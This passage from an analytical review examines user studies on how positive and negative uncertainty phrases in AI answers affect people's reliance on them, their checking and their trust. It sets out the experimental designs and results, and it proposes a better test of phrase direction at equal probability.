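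Most of the gap disappears in a fairer comparison, with positive phrases that convey a lower probability. "It could be", "Maybe it's" and "It is possible it's" scored between 8% and 20%. Nearly all the openings that expressed doubt and then added "maybe" scored between 0% and 12%.

In the most suggestive pair, five people relied on "It is possible it's" and one relied on "I'm not completely certain, maybe it's". Readers of forecasts usually take "not completely certain" to mean a probability at least about as high as "possible". If only probability mattered, the two phrases should have scored about the same, so the difference fits an effect of direction, though it amounts to only four people.

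Other rows show how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to direction. The full list contains "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, with scores of 0% and 8%, and the same phrase with "I'm" scored 20%. "It is probable" and "It is likely" are both positive and mean nearly the same thing, but 11 more people relied on the second, perhaps because "It is probable it's" sounded odd.

Nearly all the negative openings also contain "maybe", because Zhou and colleagues had to turn phrases such as "I'm not sure" into the start of an answer. Adding "I'm not sure" to "Maybe it's" reduced reliance from 16% to 4%, but people may have been reacting to two hedges instead of one. They tested no version with a negative hedge alone, such as "I'm not certain it's", or with the doubt at the end.

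The two options also don't distinguish doubting an answer from wanting to check it. Someone who chose to look up an answer after "Maybe it's" may still have thought it was probably right, so the 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" doesn't mean that the other 96% thought Marvin was wrong.

### What people learn from feedback

Zhou and colleagues then ran three versions of the game with feedback, each with 25 new people and 50 questions. Participants saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each choice whether it was correct. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

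The calibrated version of Marvin used strengtheners only for correct answers and weakeners only for wrong ones. During the first 20 questions, the overconfident version gave five wrong answers with strengtheners, and the underconfident version gave five correct answers with weakeners, such as "I'm not certain, but maybe". After question 20, all three versions were calibrated.

| Version | Good choices in miscalibrated rounds | Good choices in calibrated rounds |
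|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | – | 97% |
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully after using an underconfident version of Marvin, but not after using an overconfident one. After seeing Marvin's confident mistakes, they were even worse at judging when to rely on its hedged answers. All of the hedged answers were wrong, but these people relied on 9% of them, compared with 3% in the comparison group.

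Participants accepted 81% of the overconfident Marvin's answers with strengtheners, though only 66% of those answers were correct. The researchers say this shows participants relied on him too much, but accepting an answer with a 66% chance of being correct earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns nothing. Someone who couldn't tell which confident answers were wrong would have done best by accepting all of them. The lasting drop in performance is better evidence of harm than the 81% acceptance rate.

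In the calibrated version, people relied on 7% of weakeners in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. Users can evidently learn what a model's hedges mean if they find out quickly whether each answer was right. This might reduce any effect of a phrase's direction, since people could draw on experience as well as the wording. In the landslide game, however, positive phrases still led to more evacuations after many rounds of feedback. Players of that game had more reason to keep using the wording, because the forecasts gave only probabilities, whereas Marvin's hedges separated right from wrong answers perfectly. Most chatbot users get much less feedback than either group.

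### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) used complete answers and let people check them. They gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI help. The other three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four answers were correct and four were wrong.

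One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers began with a hedge instead of "Yes" or "No".

| Type of hedge | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | "I'm not certain" or "I'm not sure" | "but it seems to me", "but it seems like", "but I would guess" or "but I'd guess that" |
| Impersonal | "It's unclear", "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty" | "but it seems like" |

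Both types start with a negative phrase and continue with a positive one that points towards the answer. The experiment therefore compares personal with impersonal wording, and direction stays the same. These are the averages that the researchers estimated for each group:

| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
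| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges reliably lowered agreement, confidence in the AI's answers and willingness to use it, and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges had no reliable effect on any of these. However, the only reliable difference between the two types was in willingness to use the AI, so the results don't establish that the first-person hedges worked better.

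Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group even seems to favour the impersonal hedges. In the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't a reliable difference.

One explanation is that first-person hedges made people more careful with all of the AI's answers, including those without a hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who had seen impersonal hedges and 33.0% for those who had seen no hedges. Kim and colleagues didn't plan this analysis in advance, so the result is only suggestive.

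Participants' explanations fit the same account. When the researchers asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or a hard question. People distinguish between a human speaker's "X% confident" and "X% likely" in a similar way. An experiment on direction would need to avoid comparing "I'm not sure" with "It's possible", since those phrases differ both in direction and in whether they are first-person or impersonal.

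The hedges improved people's accuracy even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong, because the AI was wrong half the time and people often gained by doubting it. Impersonal hedges raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% on questions the AI got wrong, a gain of 15.2 points, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% on questions the AI got right, a loss of 11.7 points. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, the loss would outweigh the gain once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time (15.2 / 26.9), and hedges would have to be better targeted to help.

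### Wording matched to the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested targeted hedges in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For each question, the researchers measured the model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

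In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

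In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had rewritten with different levels of confidence and different lengths. The shortest version contained only a hedged answer.

| Level of confidence | Shortest version | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | I am not sure that the answer is A | Negative |
| Medium | I am somewhat sure that the answer is A | Positive |
| High | I am sure that the answer is A | Positive |

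People gave higher probabilities at each step up, with very strong statistical evidence for both. Longer explanations also made people more confident but no better at recognising correct answers.

The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence. They set two thresholds for the model's internal confidence and assigned low-confidence wording to answers below the first, medium-confidence wording to those between the two, and high-confidence wording to the rest. They kept only the ratings participants had given when the wording happened to match this rule. In these ratings, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

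Direction and confidence vary together in this experiment. The step from "somewhat sure" to "sure" changes only the strength of a positive phrase, so it is good evidence that strength affects belief. The step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" also changes the direction, which could account for some of its effect, but there is no way to tell how much. Comparing the two effects wouldn't show this either, because the phrases may not be evenly spaced in probability.

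Participants who read the longer explanations were responding to different arguments as well as different hedges. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer was A, velocity. GPT-3.5 wrote that it was "not sure" of A because the carts may have different velocities before and after the collision. When it was "somewhat sure", its reason was that the carts would be moving together in the same direction. The "because" test predicts this pattern. The shortest versions avoid this problem because they contain no reasons.

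Matching the model's wording to its confidence helped participants judge how likely its answers were to be correct, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most knew little about the subjects, so even when they noticed that an answer was doubtful, they had no better one to give.

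### Whether people check the answer

Participants in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues could look elsewhere if they doubted the AI's answer. About 93% of the answers given by people without the AI relied partly on their own internet search, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. Among participants shown first-person hedges, this share rose from 23% when the AI's answer was unhedged to 34% when it was hedged. The rise for impersonal hedges, from 19% to 27%, wasn't reliable. These figures are self-reported. Hedging had no reliable effect on clicks on the links in the AI's answers.

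In a much smaller experiment, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park measured how often people opened the source behind a chatbot's answer. People opened it 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% when it didn't. They accepted hedged answers somewhat less often, 57% versus 63% of the time when the source supported the answer and 50% versus 60% when it was unrelated.

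The experiment had only six participants, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. Together, they imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a supporting one, even though they shouldn't have known which kind it was. The effect on checking is plausible, but the experiment is too small to show the size of that effect.

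Checking an answer and accepting it don't always change together. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and showed the model's uncertainty visually instead of with hedges. One group saw a bar for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no display of uncertainty.

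| Display | Gave the same answer as the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 65.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The scores for reasoning steps made people check less without making them agree more. The highlighted words did the opposite. One participant who saw the step scores said there was no need to check because the AI had summarised the key information. Accuracy was similar in all four groups, at about 62% to 66%.

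Surprisingly, highlighting doubtful words increased agreement. Red highlights draw attention to what may be wrong, much as a negative phrase does. Perhaps the words without highlights looked safer by comparison. The experiment had no hedges to sort by direction, and all three displays showed the model's uncertainty rather than its confidence. But it does show that researchers can't assume people who accept an answer more readily have stopped checking it.

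None of these experiments tested whether positive and negative phrases differ in how often they lead users to check the model's answer. "I'm not sure" seems to encourage people to check, but "It's possible" might do so just as well.

### Choosing an action

The experiments so far have mostly measured how people answer quiz questions, and their answers had little effect on them. Zhou and colleagues told people that their score wouldn't affect their pay, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more to lose. They may think a model is probably right and still not act on its answer, or they may act on a small chance of harm because the harm would be so serious.

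Xu, Song and Lee came somewhat closer to testing actions by using Codenames, a game in which players use clues to guess words. In their experiment, 156 people played with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Medium uncertainty in plain text gave the best results for trust, satisfaction and performance, whether the model's accuracy was high or low. Trust therefore didn't fall steadily as the model expressed more uncertainty. Users may find a model careless if it always sounds sure, and may see little point in consulting it if it always sounds doubtful.

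Xu and colleagues studied the level of uncertainty, not its direction. Their examples of how models talk, "I'm sure that" and "It could be", are both positive. Researchers can therefore vary confidence over a wide range without switching to negative phrases.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, tested a more realistic decision by asking 750 people to act as recruiters and decide whether to invite students to an interview. Participants saw each student's grades, work experience and specialisation, along with a recommendation from an AI tool. Depending on the group, the tool stated the odds in a positive, negative or neutral way, for example as an 80% probability of success or a 20% probability of failure. The wording had no significant effect on decisions, but giving the tool a human-like identity made participants less likely to agree with it.

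This experiment comes closest to testing direction at equal probability with an AI source, but it tests gain-loss framing, because it changes the outcome and keeps the hedge the same. The recruiters could also judge the students from their records, unlike the people who advised the migraine patient. Percentages may also have weakened the effect by making it easy to see that the two versions were equivalent. The result therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect of "possible" and "not certain" when a user has little other information.

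### Keeping the information the same

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI-generated biographies that contained some doubtful details. One version highlighted the doubtful parts in orange, and another highlighted the reliable parts in blue. Both versions show which parts are doubtful but draw attention to opposite parts of the text, so comparing them resembles comparing negative and positive uncertainty phrases.

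Two further versions hid the doubtful details. One removed them, and the other made them vaguer, such as by changing "Paris in 1950" to "another country in the 1950s". People trusted the AI more in these two versions than in either of the highlighted ones, and they rated the quality of the answers about the same. Trust therefore depended more on whether the doubtful details were hidden or shown than on which kind of highlight was used. But trust is an attitude, and the people who trusted the AI most might still have checked its answers.

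Nobody seems to have published an experiment on what users do when a language model uses positive and negative hedges that convey the same probability. Four phrases from the share-price experiments illustrate what such a comparison would need. The table shows the average probabilities people gave after a single human forecast.

| Phrase | Probability people heard | Direction | Expected rank if users follow probability | Expected rank if users follow direction |
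|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rather likely | 59.9% | Positive | 1 | 1 |
| Not completely certain | 50.0% | Negative | 2 | 3 |
| A chance | 41.1% | Positive | 3 | 2 |
| Rather unlikely | 29.8% | Negative | 4 | 4 |

An experiment with only the first and last phrases would get the same ranking under both explanations. The existing studies have roughly this design, comparing "sure" with "not sure" or "likely" with "not sure, maybe". Adding the two middle phrases would help distinguish between the explanations. If more users accepted an answer after "there's a chance it's Paris" than after "it's not completely certain that it's Paris", probability couldn't explain the difference, provided that users took each phrase to mean the same probability from a model as they did from a human forecaster.

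The result could differ for the other two outcomes. A user may accept "there's a chance it's Paris" more readily but still check it just as often. A positive phrase about a possible side effect could make people more cautious, as positive phrases did in the landslide game. Measuring only agreement with the model would miss both possibilities.
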